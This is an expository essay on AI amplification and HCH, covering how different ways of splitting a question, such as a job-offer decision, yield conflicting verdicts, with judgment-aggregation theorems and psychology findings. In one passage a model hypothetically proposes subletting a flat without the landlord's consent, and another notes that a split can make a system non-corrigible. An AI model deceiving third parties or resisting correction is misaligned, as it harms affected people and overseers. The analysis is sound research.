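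Very small pieces can be enough for some questions. Christiano played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argued about what a picture showed. One debater might say it showed a cat because it had pointy ears, then defend that with claims about lines and angles, and so on until the judge looked at a single pixel. Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily. But looking more closely at the user's life would not settle how many visits a year are worth £9,000.

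A high-bandwidth helper could read the user's whole message and notice the mother's age without instructions, so Dai's objection is much more serious for low-bandwidth overseers. High-bandwidth overseers leave more of the choice to the people in the tree, who may make it differently.

Saunders also gave an example of a split that designers should rule out. The question is what action the user wants the system to take, and a judge divides it into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?" The helper who answers the second question will look for the best action according to a rough and possibly mistaken description of the user. Suppose the first helper infers from old messages that the user cares most about career progress. The second may then recommend resigning today and flying out on Sunday, when the user only wanted help comparing the two jobs. Saunders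 said this split is not *corrigible*, which roughly means that the resulting system may not stay open to correction by the people it serves.

### What else the designers have to fix

A manual must cover more than subquestions. The table below applies options from Ought's taxonomy to the Manchester case.

| Option | What designers have to decide | Possible effect on the job offer |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration or recursion | Whether workers take turns improving one answer or send subquestions to each other | In a chain of workers, the first draft may set the terms for everyone after it |
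| Budgets | How many calls to other workers each subquestion may use | If money gets 60 calls and family gets 10, the financial case will be much more thorough |
| Pointers | What helpers read and what they pass on unopened | A helper may never open the part of the message that gives the mother's age |
| Follow-up messages | Whether a judge can go back to a helper with another question | "Two visits a year" may become "two visits a year, and she cannot fly" |
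| Persistent answers | Whether workers can revise an answer after passing it up the tree | A late discovery about the visa may or may not reach the judge |
| Meta-execution | Whether one person chooses each subquestion or a separate tree does | The choice between topics and regrets becomes a question for more helpers |

With persistent answers, a technical detail such as the order of the work can influence a verdict. The tree begins with an empty answer, which workers improve a little at a time. When someone changes a subanswer, the system marks the answers that depend on it as out of date, so that another worker will look at them. Each worker sees at most one page of notes, so an algorithm has to decide which page comes next. Ought thought that going through all the pages repeatedly might be good enough if all that matters is reaching good answers eventually. With a fixed number of edits,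 though, the work might stop after someone has updated the salary but before anyone has looked at the visa.

Ought was mainly interested in which tasks such mechanisms could solve, but it also suggested instructing helpers to return whatever is most helpful to the person who asked. So amplification relies on people's ordinary sense of "helpful" for small questions to define it for large ones. This works for a question like 300 × 5,019. But a helper asked what the user's mother would lose must first decide, without guidance from the instruction, whether the judge needs a number of visits or a warning about her age.

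### Who writes the manual

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano describes engineers at Google who believe that the AI system they built serves the user's interests reasonably well. A user with different beliefs may disagree, which Christiano considers normal for any product, however good its makers' intentions. The engineers can also count deferring to the user as part of serving the user's interests, but Christiano adds that these evaluations must "bottom out somewhere".

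Suppose the Manchester user believes that weekly video calls would mean as much to their mother as monthly visits. The engineers could tell helpers to accept this, since the user knows her and the engineers do not. But if the user also believes, wrongly, that the visa would stay valid after they lost their job, helpers would serve the user badly by accepting that. The engineers therefore have to specify in the manual which beliefs helpers should correct, using their own idea of the user's interests.

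Judgments of the same advice can also depend on whom the AI system acts for. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks whether designers should frame an artificial agent's choices one at a time, as a person would face them, or consider the expected combined effect of all the choices that agents of that type make. The framing matters most when the choices involve risk. Suppose that accepting a job abroad leaves nine users in ten £9,000 better off after a year, and the tenth £40,000 worse off because the firm fails. The average gain is 0.9 × £9,000 − 0.1 × £40,000 = £4,100. A developer advising 10,000 such users could expect them to gain £41 million in total, but a single user with no savings might still sensibly refuse. Judges could therefore favour opposite replies depending on whether their manual tells them to ask "What could happen to this user?" or "What happens if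 we give everyone this advice?"

Giving the choice to the user would avoid some of this. The philosopher Alex Horne discusses the related problem of which ideal version of yourself should have authority over you. He considers a democratic solution and one modelled on trusteeship, but concludes that your actual self is completely free to choose. Similarly, the user could tell the model to look for regrets first and ignore small differences in pay. But nobody can review thousands of subquestions, and developers use the tree's verdicts in training long before most users arrive. Users can realistically set a few priorities, and the developers' defaults will decide the rest.

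### What to do when splits disagree

The simplest policy is to fix one split beforehand. Alice's team might require every judge of a career question to ask about money, work and family, and then about any loss the user could not reverse. Users in similar situations would get similar advice, and critics could read the procedure and object to it. But every tree would share the team's oversights, such as forgetting about the visa. And a list that works for job offers may work badly for laser eye surgery, so the team would need many lists and a way to decide which one applies.

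Averaging the results of several splits makes any single oversight matter less. Suppose the judge who splits by topic is 65% confident that "accept" is the more helpful reply, and the judge who splits by regret is 40% confident. The average is 52.5%, so "accept" narrowly wins. Suppose the designers then add a split that asks what the user would miss about each place, which is nearly the same as asking about regrets and also gives 40%. The average falls to 48.3%, and "decline" wins. The designers have to decide which splits count as different and how much weight each deserves, and their decision can change which reply wins.

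An average can also be worse than every answer that went into it. If one tree's answer is four years in Singapore and another's is staying at home, the average is two years, which may be too short for the promotion but long enough for the user to miss their mother's last healthy years.

A more cautious policy is to accept only what all admissible splits support and otherwise to abstain. *Decision framing in judgment aggregation* (Cariani, Pauly and Snyder, 2008) describes a standard model in which the group must reach a verdict on every issue, and this policy drops that requirement. The user would still get the advice not to resign before the contract arrives. But agreement becomes rarer as the list of splits grows. If each of ten splits independently supports the right verdict 95% of the time, all ten support it only 60% of the time. Designers therefore have to say what makes a split admissible,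 since otherwise an irrelevant split, such as one by star sign, could block any answer. Abstaining can also have the same result for the user as declining the offer, for example if it expires on Friday and no answer comes until Saturday.

The remaining policy is to let the amplified judge choose the split, much as judges in Ought's game could ask the experts which procedure to use. This puts the most thought into the choice and doesn't require Alice's team to foresee every case. But "Which split should we use?" is too hard a question for one person, so the judge has to split it too. One helper might compare the splits by how often they have given good advice and another by how much they leave out, and the two helpers may recommend different splits. The judge then needs a way to choose between these comparisons, which raises the same problem again.

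Robinson (2025), in *The AI-design regress*, finds the same problem in the design of AI systems that make moral decisions. When people disagree about both the right decision and the method for reaching it, designers should avoid arbitrary choices, but trying to avoid them leads to a regress. Robinson argues that existing proposals stop the regress at a point either too arbitrary or too hard to implement, and offers a new strategy meant to improve on them.

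A regress does not always leave the verdict open. Suppose the split by topic gives "accept" a score of 60 out of 100 and the split by regret gives it 40. The judge is unsure which of two rules to use for combining them. One rule takes the average, 50. A more cautious rule takes the point halfway between the average and the lower score, 45. Still unsure, the judge applies both rules to these results and gets 47.5 and 46.25. Each round reduces the gap to a quarter of its previous size, and the scores approach

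40 + 20/3 ≈ 46.7.

If "accept" needs at least 50, the judge can decline without ever deciding which rule is right.

But suppose the cautious rule always takes the lower score. It gives 40 in every round, while the average falls from 50 to 45 to 42.5 and approaches 40. If the judge gives the cautious result only 1% of the weight in the average, the scores still approach 40, but more slowly. A rule whose score never changes can therefore determine the result even if the judge hardly trusts it. Someone also still had to choose the two rules and decide that the judge should use the same ones in every round.

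### When a range of answers is enough

All four policies would matter less if a helpful answer only had to fall within an acceptable range. People rarely think a question has a single most helpful reply, and a designer might be satisfied as long as every reasonable split leads to an answer in that range.

This view is right for many requests. Suppose a user wants an itinerary for three days in Lisbon. One judge splits the question by neighbourhood and prefers the plan with the least walking. Another splits it by opening hours and prefers one that avoids queues. If the user would be equally happy with either, developers can train on either verdict. But the model must follow one plan throughout. If it uses the first for Tuesday and the second for Wednesday, the user may visit the same museum twice. Switching plans could be much worse with the job offer. The model might help the user resign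 based on one verdict and then let the new contract lapse based on the other.

A range is little help when one split leads to approving an action and another leads to rejecting it. Suppose the user accepts the job, has eight months left on a lease in Manchester and asks the model to deal with it. The model proposes to sublet the flat without telling the landlord, although the lease requires consent. A judge who splits the question into costs and risks approves, because this would save £7,000 and the landlord would probably never find out. A judge who asks who would be affected, and whether each of them has agreed, rejects the plan. The range now includes both answers, so it rules nothing out. Designers could block any action that is hard to undo if at least one admissible split leads to rejecting it. That is sensible for signing contracts or moving money, but designers would still have to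 decide which splits are admissible.

The range also fails as a safeguard if developers choose the split after seeing the verdicts. *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) gives the example of a central bank whose board decides by majority vote. The chair wants the board to conclude that prices will rise but knows that most members disagree. So the chair replaces that question with two others: whether the economy will grow, and whether growth would mean higher prices.

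| Question | First member | Second member | Third member | Board's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will prices rise? | Yes | No | No | No, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Will the economy grow? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Would growth mean higher prices? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, by 2 votes to 1 |

Both new claims pass, and together they imply that prices will rise. Every member has answered honestly and consistently. Dietrich leaves open whether the chair wants higher interest rates or sincerely expects inflation and thinks the board is wrong. Similarly, a developer who prefers "accept" could pick the split by topic and sincerely consider it the better method.

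A more sophisticated rule for combining answers would not easily prevent this manipulation. Dietrich considers two conditions that limit it. The group's verdict on a claim should depend only on what members think of that claim, and the group should adopt any view that all its members share, even if that view is only implied by their other answers. For almost any set of questions, if members can hold any consistent views and the group must always reach a complete and consistent verdict, the only rules that meet both conditions copy one fixed member's answers.

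Trying many splits also makes it more likely that a bad answer will be approved by luck. If each of 20 splits has an independent 5% chance of getting it approved, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Ought ran the same risk when it searched for the best percentile and threshold in its film review study.

Designers could reduce this risk by publishing the split before they see any verdicts, just as medical researchers register, before a trial begins, the outcome they will measure. They would still sometimes need to change the manual. If the published split led to approval of the secret sublet, Alice's team might reasonably add a question about consent. It should then apply the new manual to both new and past cases, including past cases where the old manual gave the answer the team wanted.

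## Whether consistent judgments can give opposite answers under different splits

In Dietrich's central bank example, honest and consistent votes implied a forecast that most of the board rejected, so better training would not have changed the result. The same may be true of some disagreements between splits in amplification. Researchers in law, economics and philosophy have studied such cases in courts and committees and worked out when consistent people can get opposite answers by dividing a question differently.

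### Three judges and a contract

*The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) describes a court of three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. By law, the defendant is liable only if a valid contract existed and the defendant's conduct breached it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the conduct breach it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
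| Judge X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge Y | No | Yes | No |
| Judge Z | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The defendant is liable if the judges vote on each issue and apply the law to the results, but not if they vote directly on liability. Kornhauser and Sager call this the *doctrinal paradox*. Voting on the separate issues is the *premise-based* procedure, and voting on the final question is the *conclusion-based* procedure.

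All three judges apply the law correctly to their own findings. Judges Y and Z both think the claim fails, but for different reasons, so separate votes on the two issues don't show that they agree on the verdict. A single judge with a settled view on both issues would reach the same verdict whether asked about each issue separately or about the claim as a whole.

Adding judges can make the paradox more common. Suppose each judge has a 60% chance of accepting each requirement, independently of the other requirement and of the other judges, and so a 36% chance of accepting both. With three judges, the two procedures disagree about 12% of the time. With 101 judges, they disagree about 96% of the time, because a majority nearly always accepts each requirement while a majority rejects liability. Using several judges for each step, as Ought did, can reduce the effect of occasional mistakes, but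 it does not remove this conflict, which can arise even when no judge makes a mistake.

Which procedure is better depends partly on what the group is deciding. Kornhauser and Sager give the example of three friends choosing a restaurant. Patricia thinks the bistro has better food, while Lisa and Jane think the rib house does. Jane still prefers the bistro because it is around the corner, so two of the three want the bistro. If they voted first on what matters, food would win, and a second vote on whose food is better would choose the rib house. Sending them there would be absurd, because each friend has the final say over her own preferences and owes nobody a justification. A judge can be wrong about whether a contract is valid, so a court has more reason to care how its members reached their conclusions.

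Deciding whether advice is helpful involves both kinds of question. Judges can be wrong about the Manchester user's visa, but they have no special authority over how much the user would mind seeing their mother less often.

The problem also arises with numerical answers. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, recall Francis Galton's experiment at an English agricultural fair, where about 800 people guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. The median can work very well for a single question, but Dietrich and List show how it can go wrong when several questions are linked. In their example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its gross domestic product (GDP), which is the product of the other two.

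| | Output per worker | Workers | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | €116,000 | 25 million | €2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | €87,000 | 39 million | €3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | €106,000 | 26 million | €2,756 billion |
| Median | €106,000 | 26 million | €2,900 billion |
| Average | €103,000 | 30 million | €3,016 billion |

Each expert's estimate of GDP equals their estimate of output per worker multiplied by their estimate of the number of workers. But multiplying the median output per worker by the median number of workers gives €2,756 billion, while the median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion. A government that planned to build a new port only if GDP would exceed €2,800 billion would build it after asking about GDP directly, but not after asking about the two components. Averages conflict too, since the average output per worker (€103,000) multiplied by the average number of workers (30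 million) is €3,090 billion, while the average estimate of GDP is €3,016 billion.

### Bonn or Berlin

In the court and expert examples, the conflict is between splitting a question and asking it whole. Cariani and colleagues describe a conflict between two equally detailed splits. In 1991 the German parliament debated whether to move from Bonn to Berlin. Cariani and colleagues imagine a three-member committee that must choose Bonn or Berlin for the parliament and for the government. The first member wants to move both, the second only the parliament, and the third only the government.

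| | Move the parliament? | Move the government? | Keep them in the same city? | Move both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Suppose the committee treats the first two questions as basic. A majority wants to move the parliament and a majority wants to move the government, so the premise-based answer to "Move both?" is yes.

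Now suppose the committee asks whether to move the parliament and whether to keep the parliament and government together. It votes to move the parliament and to separate the two, so the government stays in Bonn and the answer to "Move both?" is no. The members' views are the same as before, and the two frames are equivalent because each member's answers in one determine their answers in the other. The committee lost no information when it changed the questions, unlike the judges of Ought's film reviews, who saw only extracts.

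Cariani and colleagues regard a third frame as equally good, in which the committee votes on whether to move the government and whether to keep the government and the parliament together. The committee votes to move the government and to separate the two, so the parliament stays where it is. Each frame therefore produces exactly the outcome one member wanted, and whoever picks the frame decides which member gets their way.

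The German parliament considered a motion against separating the institutions, so asking whether they should be together is realistic, even if asking about each one separately might seem more natural. Cariani and colleagues see no reason to think that every decision has one primary formulation. Some decisions may have one, however. For example, the evidence that a contract was valid often differs from the evidence that someone breached it, which gives a court a good reason to consider those issues separately.

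None of these papers discusses amplification, but the job offer could produce the same pattern. Suppose three judges agree that the user should accept only if the move is good for their career and their mother would cope. The first judge thinks both conditions hold, the second thinks only the career condition does, and the third thinks only that the mother would cope. If the judges vote on each condition separately, a majority says yes to both, so the verdict is "accept". Under another split, they might vote on whether the move is good for the user's career and whether the two conditions have the same answer. A majority says yes to the first question and no to the second, which implies that the mother would not cope, so the verdict is "decline".

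Both splits contain two questions at the same depth, and both use majority votes followed by valid inference. So opposite verdicts don't require mistakes, missing facts or different combining rules. The example proves only that this can happen, since the judges' views were chosen to produce it.

### When the order matters

*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List 2002) covers individuals as well as groups, so it is relevant to HCH, which consists of copies of one person rather than a committee that votes. In the model, an agent starts with an initial disposition on each claim, which is the answer the agent would give if it considered that claim alone. The agent then goes through the claims in some order. If earlier decisions imply that a claim is true or false, the agent accepts the implication. Otherwise the agent follows the initial disposition. The outcome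 is path-dependent if a different order can change it.

List gives the example of someone inclined to accept all of these claims:

- Young people should be free to decide their own plans after school.
- If they should be free to do so, compulsory national service is unjustified.
- Compulsory national service reduces youth crime.
- If it reduces youth crime, it is justified.
- Compulsory national service is justified.

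If the person starts with the claims about freedom, they conclude that national service is unjustified. They then accept that it reduces crime, so they have to deny that reducing crime would justify it. If they start with the claims about crime, they conclude that national service is justified. They still accept that young people's freedom to make their own plans would rule it out, so they have to deny that young people should have that freedom. Every inference is valid in both cases.

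This person's dispositions fail *strong consistency*, which requires that everything a person accepts could be true at once. The failure is easy to miss because the person never answers both yes and no to the same question.

*Deductive closure* requires a person to accept every claim on the agenda that follows from other claims they accept. Suppose a helper believes that the Manchester user's visa will end if the job does and that the firm will cut the job in June, but has no view on whether the visa will end in June. These beliefs could all be true together, so they are strongly consistent, but they are not deductively closed.

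List proved that two orders can lead to opposite answers on a claim if and only if the agent's dispositions violate strong consistency with respect to that claim. If the dispositions are strongly consistent but not deductively closed, no two orders give opposite answers, but one order can settle a claim that another leaves open. For example, the helper will conclude that the visa ends in June if the other two claims come first, but will leave the visa question open if it comes first, and the procedure never returns to it. If the dispositions are both strongly consistent and deductively closed, the order makes no difference.

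If one person reaches opposite answers in this model, their judgments always contain a hidden inconsistency. More thought may still not produce a single answer, because there can be several ways to remove an inconsistency, as in Freivogel's simulations. The person in List's example could deny that young people should be free to plan their own lives, or could give up both the claim that national service is justified and one of the claims about crime. Both positions are consistent, but they differ on whether national service is justified.

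### Consistent members, inconsistent groups

The problem is harder for groups, whose judgments can conflict even when each member's judgments are consistent. List describes a government of three ministers who all agree that increasing spending on education, health and defence together requires raising taxes.

| | More for education? | More for health? | More for defence? | Raise taxes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
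| Minister 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Minister 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Minister 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the government votes on taxes first, it rejects a tax rise, approves more money for education and health, and then has to refuse more money for defence. If it votes on spending first, it approves all three increases and then has to raise taxes, although every minister opposes a tax rise.

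List proved that no voting rule can prevent this for every combination of consistent views if the rule treats members equally, decides each claim by the votes on that claim, and settles every claim. For many combinations of views, however, the order of voting does not matter.

Path dependence also gives members a reason to vote dishonestly. If taxes come first and the third minister cares most about defence, she can vote against health spending she supports. Health then fails, which leaves room for defence.

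Requiring a larger majority can prevent opposite answers. *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) bases the required majority on the largest set of claims that cannot all be true, but could be if any one of them were dropped. If this set contains z claims and the group has n members, opposite answers become impossible when accepting a claim takes more than n − n/z votes. The ministers' set contains five claims: the three spending increases, the refusal to raise taxes, and the rule linking them. The ministers would therefore need more than four-fifths of the votes, which means unanimity in a group of three. If ten claims were linked like this, the group would need more than nine-tenths. Larger trees may therefore require majorities so large that many questions stay open.

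Some orders are clearly worse than others. Dietrich and List describe a government in which majorities accept three claims: that a country has no weapons of mass destruction, that the government should act against it if and only if it has such weapons, and that the government should act. If the government starts with the first two claims, it concludes that it should not act. If it starts with the last two, it concludes that the country has the weapons. In the second order, a decision about what to do settles a question of fact, so designers have a good reason to put factual questions first.

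Dietrich (2015), in *Aggregation theory and the relevance of some issues to others*, extends this idea from a single order to a graph that specifies which claims are premises for which others. The group decides the premises before anything that depends on them, and Dietrich proves that the results are consistent under certain conditions. A tree of subquestions looks more like such a graph than like a single sequence. But someone has to decide which claims are premises, and in the Bonn case it is not obvious whether keeping the institutions together is a reason for moving the parliament or a consequence of where each one goes.

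### Rules that give the same answer in every frame

Designers might instead look for a combining rule that makes the choice of frame irrelevant. Cariani and colleagues call such a rule *translation invariant*. The idea comes from the philosophy of science, where some had proposed measuring how close a false theory is to the truth by counting the basic statements it gets wrong. David Miller objected in 1974 that restating the theory with different basic statements could change the count.

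Let v₁, …, vₙ be the complete sets of answers that n members give, F the combining rule, and τ a translation from one frame into another. The rule is translation invariant if, for every translation and every combination of answers,

τ(F(v₁, …, vₙ)) = F(τ(v₁), …, τ(vₙ)).

Combining the answers and then translating the result must give the same outcome as translating the answers and then combining them. Premise-based majority voting does not meet this requirement in the Bonn example.

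A simple way to pass it is to treat each member's complete plan as a single option and choose the most popular one. If two of the three members wanted to move only the parliament, that plan would win in every frame. But all three want different plans, so the committee needs a way to break the tie. It could follow the member with the lowest number, but then it would no longer treat the members equally.

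This drawback is unavoidable when there are enough questions and the group must settle all of them. Suppose three members hold plans a, b and c, and there are at least two other plans that nobody holds. A translation can swap two unheld plans without affecting any member's view. If the rule's result were one of those plans, the swap would change the result even though the inputs were the same, so the result must be a plan that someone holds. Suppose it is a. If a translation swaps a and b, translation invariance requires the result to become b. But the inputs are still the same three plans, only from different people, so treating members equally requires the result to remain a, and no rule can meet both requirements.

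The general result applies only with at least log₂(n + 2) independent yes-or-no questions, where n is the number of members. For three members this is about 2.3, so the two basic questions in the Bonn example are too few. A strange rule would satisfy both conditions in that example. It follows any plan that at least two members share and, if all three differ, chooses the one plan nobody wants, which is to leave everything in Bonn. A third independent question would rule this out. A panel of 1,000 judges would need only ten questions for the result to apply, and an amplification tree could easily contain that many.

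The conflict disappears if the group may leave issues undecided. It can then accept only what all the plans tied for first place have in common. The committee would not decide where to put either institution, but would agree that at least one should move. This method treats members equally and gives the same result in every frame.

A translation-invariant rule still has to ignore how similar two plans are, because Cariani and colleagues prove that the only measure of distance unaffected by translation treats any two different plans as equally far apart. Suppose 90 out of 100 judges favour accepting the job offer, but every judge gives a different set of answers to the smaller questions. All 100 sets tie, so the group reaches no verdict on the offer despite the large majority, which most designers would find hard to accept.

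Cariani and colleagues want translation invariance mainly for groups that cannot agree on a frame and have nobody with the authority to choose one. Designers of an amplification system have that authority, so they may reasonably prefer to choose a good frame and defend it.

### The arithmetic of passing every step

Under Ought's weakest-link rule, a root claim fails if any step fails, so the number of steps matters. If an argument has k steps, all sound, and judges pass each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the whole argument passes with probability 0.9ᵏ.

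| Sound steps | Chance that all of them pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 7 | 48% |
| 10 | 35% |

If one expert splits a true claim into five sound steps and another splits it into seven, the first tree will probably pass and the second will probably fail. For a five-step tree to pass 90% of the time, the judges would have to pass each step about 98% of the time. Splitting may achieve this by making each step easier to judge, but the gain must outweigh the extra chances to fail.

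The strict rule also protects against flawed arguments. If one of the five steps is flawed and the judges pass flawed steps 30% of the time, the argument passes 0.3 × 0.9⁴, or about 20%, of the time. Ought accepted losing some true claims in return for this protection.

These figures assume that the steps fail independently. If one misleading instruction causes all the failures, the five steps may fail together, and the argument could pass as much as 90% of the time. If no two steps ever fail together, it passes only 50% of the time. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) attributes the weakness of panels of language models to correlated errors, which can make nine judges' votes worth only about two independent ones. That paper concerns several judges evaluating the same item, but a misunderstanding shared by all the judges could also affect several steps of one tree.

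The weakest-link rule can also be too lenient. Suppose the move to Singapore will work out only if five independent things go well, and a judge gives each an 80% chance. With a threshold of 50%, every step passes, so the verdict is that the move will work out. But asked whether all five will go well, the same judge should give a credence of 0.8⁵, or 33%, and the claim fails.

The judge's credences are coherent in both cases, and the conflict appears only when the rule turns them into yes-or-no answers. The judge accepts each of the five claims and also accepts, with a credence of 67%, that at least one of them is false. This is a form of the lottery paradox, and it violates strong consistency. List's result then implies that two orders of the questions lead to opposite answers. If the five claims come first, the judge concludes that everything will go well. If the question about all five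 comes first, the judge accepts that something will go wrong, then accepts four of the claims, and has to conclude that whichever claim comes last is false.

List's model covers only acceptance and rejection, which List considers more suitable for claims about values than for claims about facts. Applying the model to credences above a threshold therefore extends it. But the arithmetic shows that even one person who makes no errors can give opposite answers under two splits if the combining rule discards the probabilities.

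Keeping the probabilities solves the problem for that person, who will get 33% either way, but it does not always solve it for a panel. Suppose one judge gives the firm a 90% chance of surviving, and the user a 10% chance of being happy there if it does. Another judge gives 10% and 90%. Each judge therefore sees a 9% chance that the firm will survive and the user will be happy. If the designers average the judges' answers to each step and then multiply, they get 50% × 50%, or 25%.

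### How far the results apply to amplification

Copies of one person who see only fragments of a question resemble List's agent with dispositions formed in isolation. This comparison is an inference, since List did not have amplification in mind. One copy may agree that people should take career opportunities while they are young, and another that nobody should move far from an elderly parent who lives alone. If the user is young, these answers favor opposite verdicts on the job offer, but neither copy sees both. If the copies' dispositions are inconsistent about the offer, some pair of orders will produce opposite verdicts. List's theorem does not show that a sensible designer would ever choose either of those orders.

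A pool of different judges resembles List's group, except that each judge may answer only some of the questions. Suppose Ann thinks the move is good for the user's career but that the mother would not cope, while Ben disagrees with her on both points. Both would advise declining. If Ann answers the question about career and Ben answers the one about the mother, both answers are yes and the verdict is "accept". If they swap questions, both answers are no and the verdict is "decline". Changing who answers which question can therefore reverse the verdict even when the split, the wording and everyone's views stay the same.

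The procedures in these models are more rigid than amplification has to be. List's agent cannot go back on an earlier decision, and Ought's judges were similarly restricted when they had to assume that all the subclaims were true. But the person at the top of an HCH tree can question a surprising subanswer and ask for another. Helpers can also send up reasons instead of bare verdicts. If the judge learned that Ann and Ben both opposed the move, for different reasons, the conflict would be obvious. The judge would still have to decide whether the separate answers or the overall opinions should count.

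The theorems also assume that the connections between claims are clear. A court has a legal rule for getting from contract and breach to liability, but people may disagree about how career and family determine whether to accept a job. Dietrich and List (2026) treat the connection as another question for the group to answer. The problem therefore remains when people disagree about the connection, and the verdict can depend on one more judgment.

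List's result for groups covers every possible combination of consistent views, but real judges may be more alike. Majority voting works well if the judges can be ordered, perhaps from most cautious to most adventurous, so that for every claim, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of judges, the middle judge then agrees with the majority on every claim, so the order of the questions makes no difference. The three judges of the job offer cannot be ordered this way. The judge who thinks both conditions hold would have to be in the middle to fit the votes on the conditions, but at one end to fit the votes on the verdict. Shared training might make judges easier to order, but it could do so by giving them the same blind spots.

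Designers of an amplification system can also drop two requirements that matter more in a democracy. Unlike citizens, hired judges have no right to an equal say, so the designers could let one trusted person's answers decide every question. HCH already does this in a sense, because all its members are copies of the same person. The designers could also let the tree return no verdict when its answers conflict. Either choice removes the conflict between equal treatment and translation invariance. But relying on one person works only if that person's answers to isolated fragments are consistent with each other, and a tree that often returns no verdict will leave developers without a rating in many of the cases where they most need it.

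## How splitting and wording change people's judgments

HCH relies on one person's answers to separate questions being consistent with each other. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s by splitting or wording the same question in two ways and comparing the answers. In most of these experiments, people estimate probabilities, so researchers can use the rules of probability to show that two answers conflict even when nobody knows which is right.

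### Parts that add up to more than the whole

In a study of causes of death in the United States, one group of participants put the probability of a natural cause at 58%. Others judged the causes separately and gave 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attack and 33% for other natural causes, which adds up to 73%. These three categories cover every natural cause, so the two figures should have been the same.

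Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explained such results by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description A has a support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

If H is a broad description and H₁ and H₂ are its parts, the theory assumes that

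s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂).

Naming the parts, which psychologists call *unpacking*, may remind people of possibilities they had forgotten or make them pay more attention to ones they knew about. Suppose a helper estimates how likely the user from Manchester is to come home from Singapore within three years. If coming home has a support of 4 and staying has 6, the answer is 4/10, or 40%. If the question mentions that the firm might fail, the mother might fall ill or the user might be lonely, the support for coming home could rise to 6, and the answer to 6/12, or 50%. If the question instead lists reasons for staying, and the support for staying rises to 9, the answer falls to 4/13, or 31%.

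Experts' judgments also change when possibilities are listed separately. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half saw a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%, while those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%. The probability of gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. Redelmeier and colleagues had told both groups that their figures should add up to 100%, so a doctor checking either list for consistency would have found nothing wrong.

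The list can also change what people do. In another experiment, 148 medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache who had taken steroids for years. When the description named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan. When it also named four more serious conditions, 32% did.

Forgetting doesn't explain every case. Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old heart attack patient to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for dying later but within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer. Only one of these outcomes can happen, yet the estimates add up to 164%. Physicians don't need to be reminded that a patient who survives this year may die in five years, so they were probably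 giving too much weight to whichever outcome they were asked about.

The problem disappeared when there were only two outcomes. Half of 149 medical students judged the probability that the patient would survive his hospital stay, and the other half judged the probability that he would die. Their averages were 78% and 21%, which total 99%, close to the 100% that support theory predicts. But *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* reports that when people in an earlier study updated their beliefs on new evidence, their probabilities for two complementary hypotheses added up to only 91.6% on average.

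Letting people answer in words makes little difference to how splitting affects their judgments. *Medicine in words and numbers* compared verbal, numerical and combined scales for judging diagnoses in three invented cases. Naming more diagnoses changed the judgments in all three cases, and the totals were too high on every scale.

### What a list leaves out

Engineers use fault trees to sort the things that could go wrong with a system into categories. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how well people notice a missing category. Their tree for a car that won't start had seven main branches: the battery, the starter, the ignition, the fuel system, other parts of the engine, vandalism, and all other problems. Experienced mechanics imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and said how many belonged under each branch.

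Some mechanics saw a tree with three of the branches removed. The cases from those branches belonged under "all other problems", but the mechanics put only about half as many cases there as they should have. Students with no special knowledge of cars did worse. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people considered a branch more important when it was split in two, while extra detail within the branches had little effect.

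So if the judge of the job offer adds an "anything else" question to catch omissions such as the visa, helpers will probably still give those omissions too little weight. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for this effect. People may fail to think of the missing causes, may be unsure which causes belong under which heading, or may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Adding helpers would work well if the problem is forgetting, but not if it is misplaced trust, because each new helper would trust the same list.

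### Starting from equal shares

A list of categories can influence people's judgments even if it leaves nothing out. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's probabilities tend towards an equal share for each category listed. They suggest that a typical person starts by giving all the categories the same probability and then adjusts too little for what they know.

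*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models the result as a mixture of the evidence and an equal share. If E is the probability that the evidence alone would suggest, n is the number of categories and w is the weight on the evidence, the judged probability is

P = w × E + (1 − w) × 1/n.

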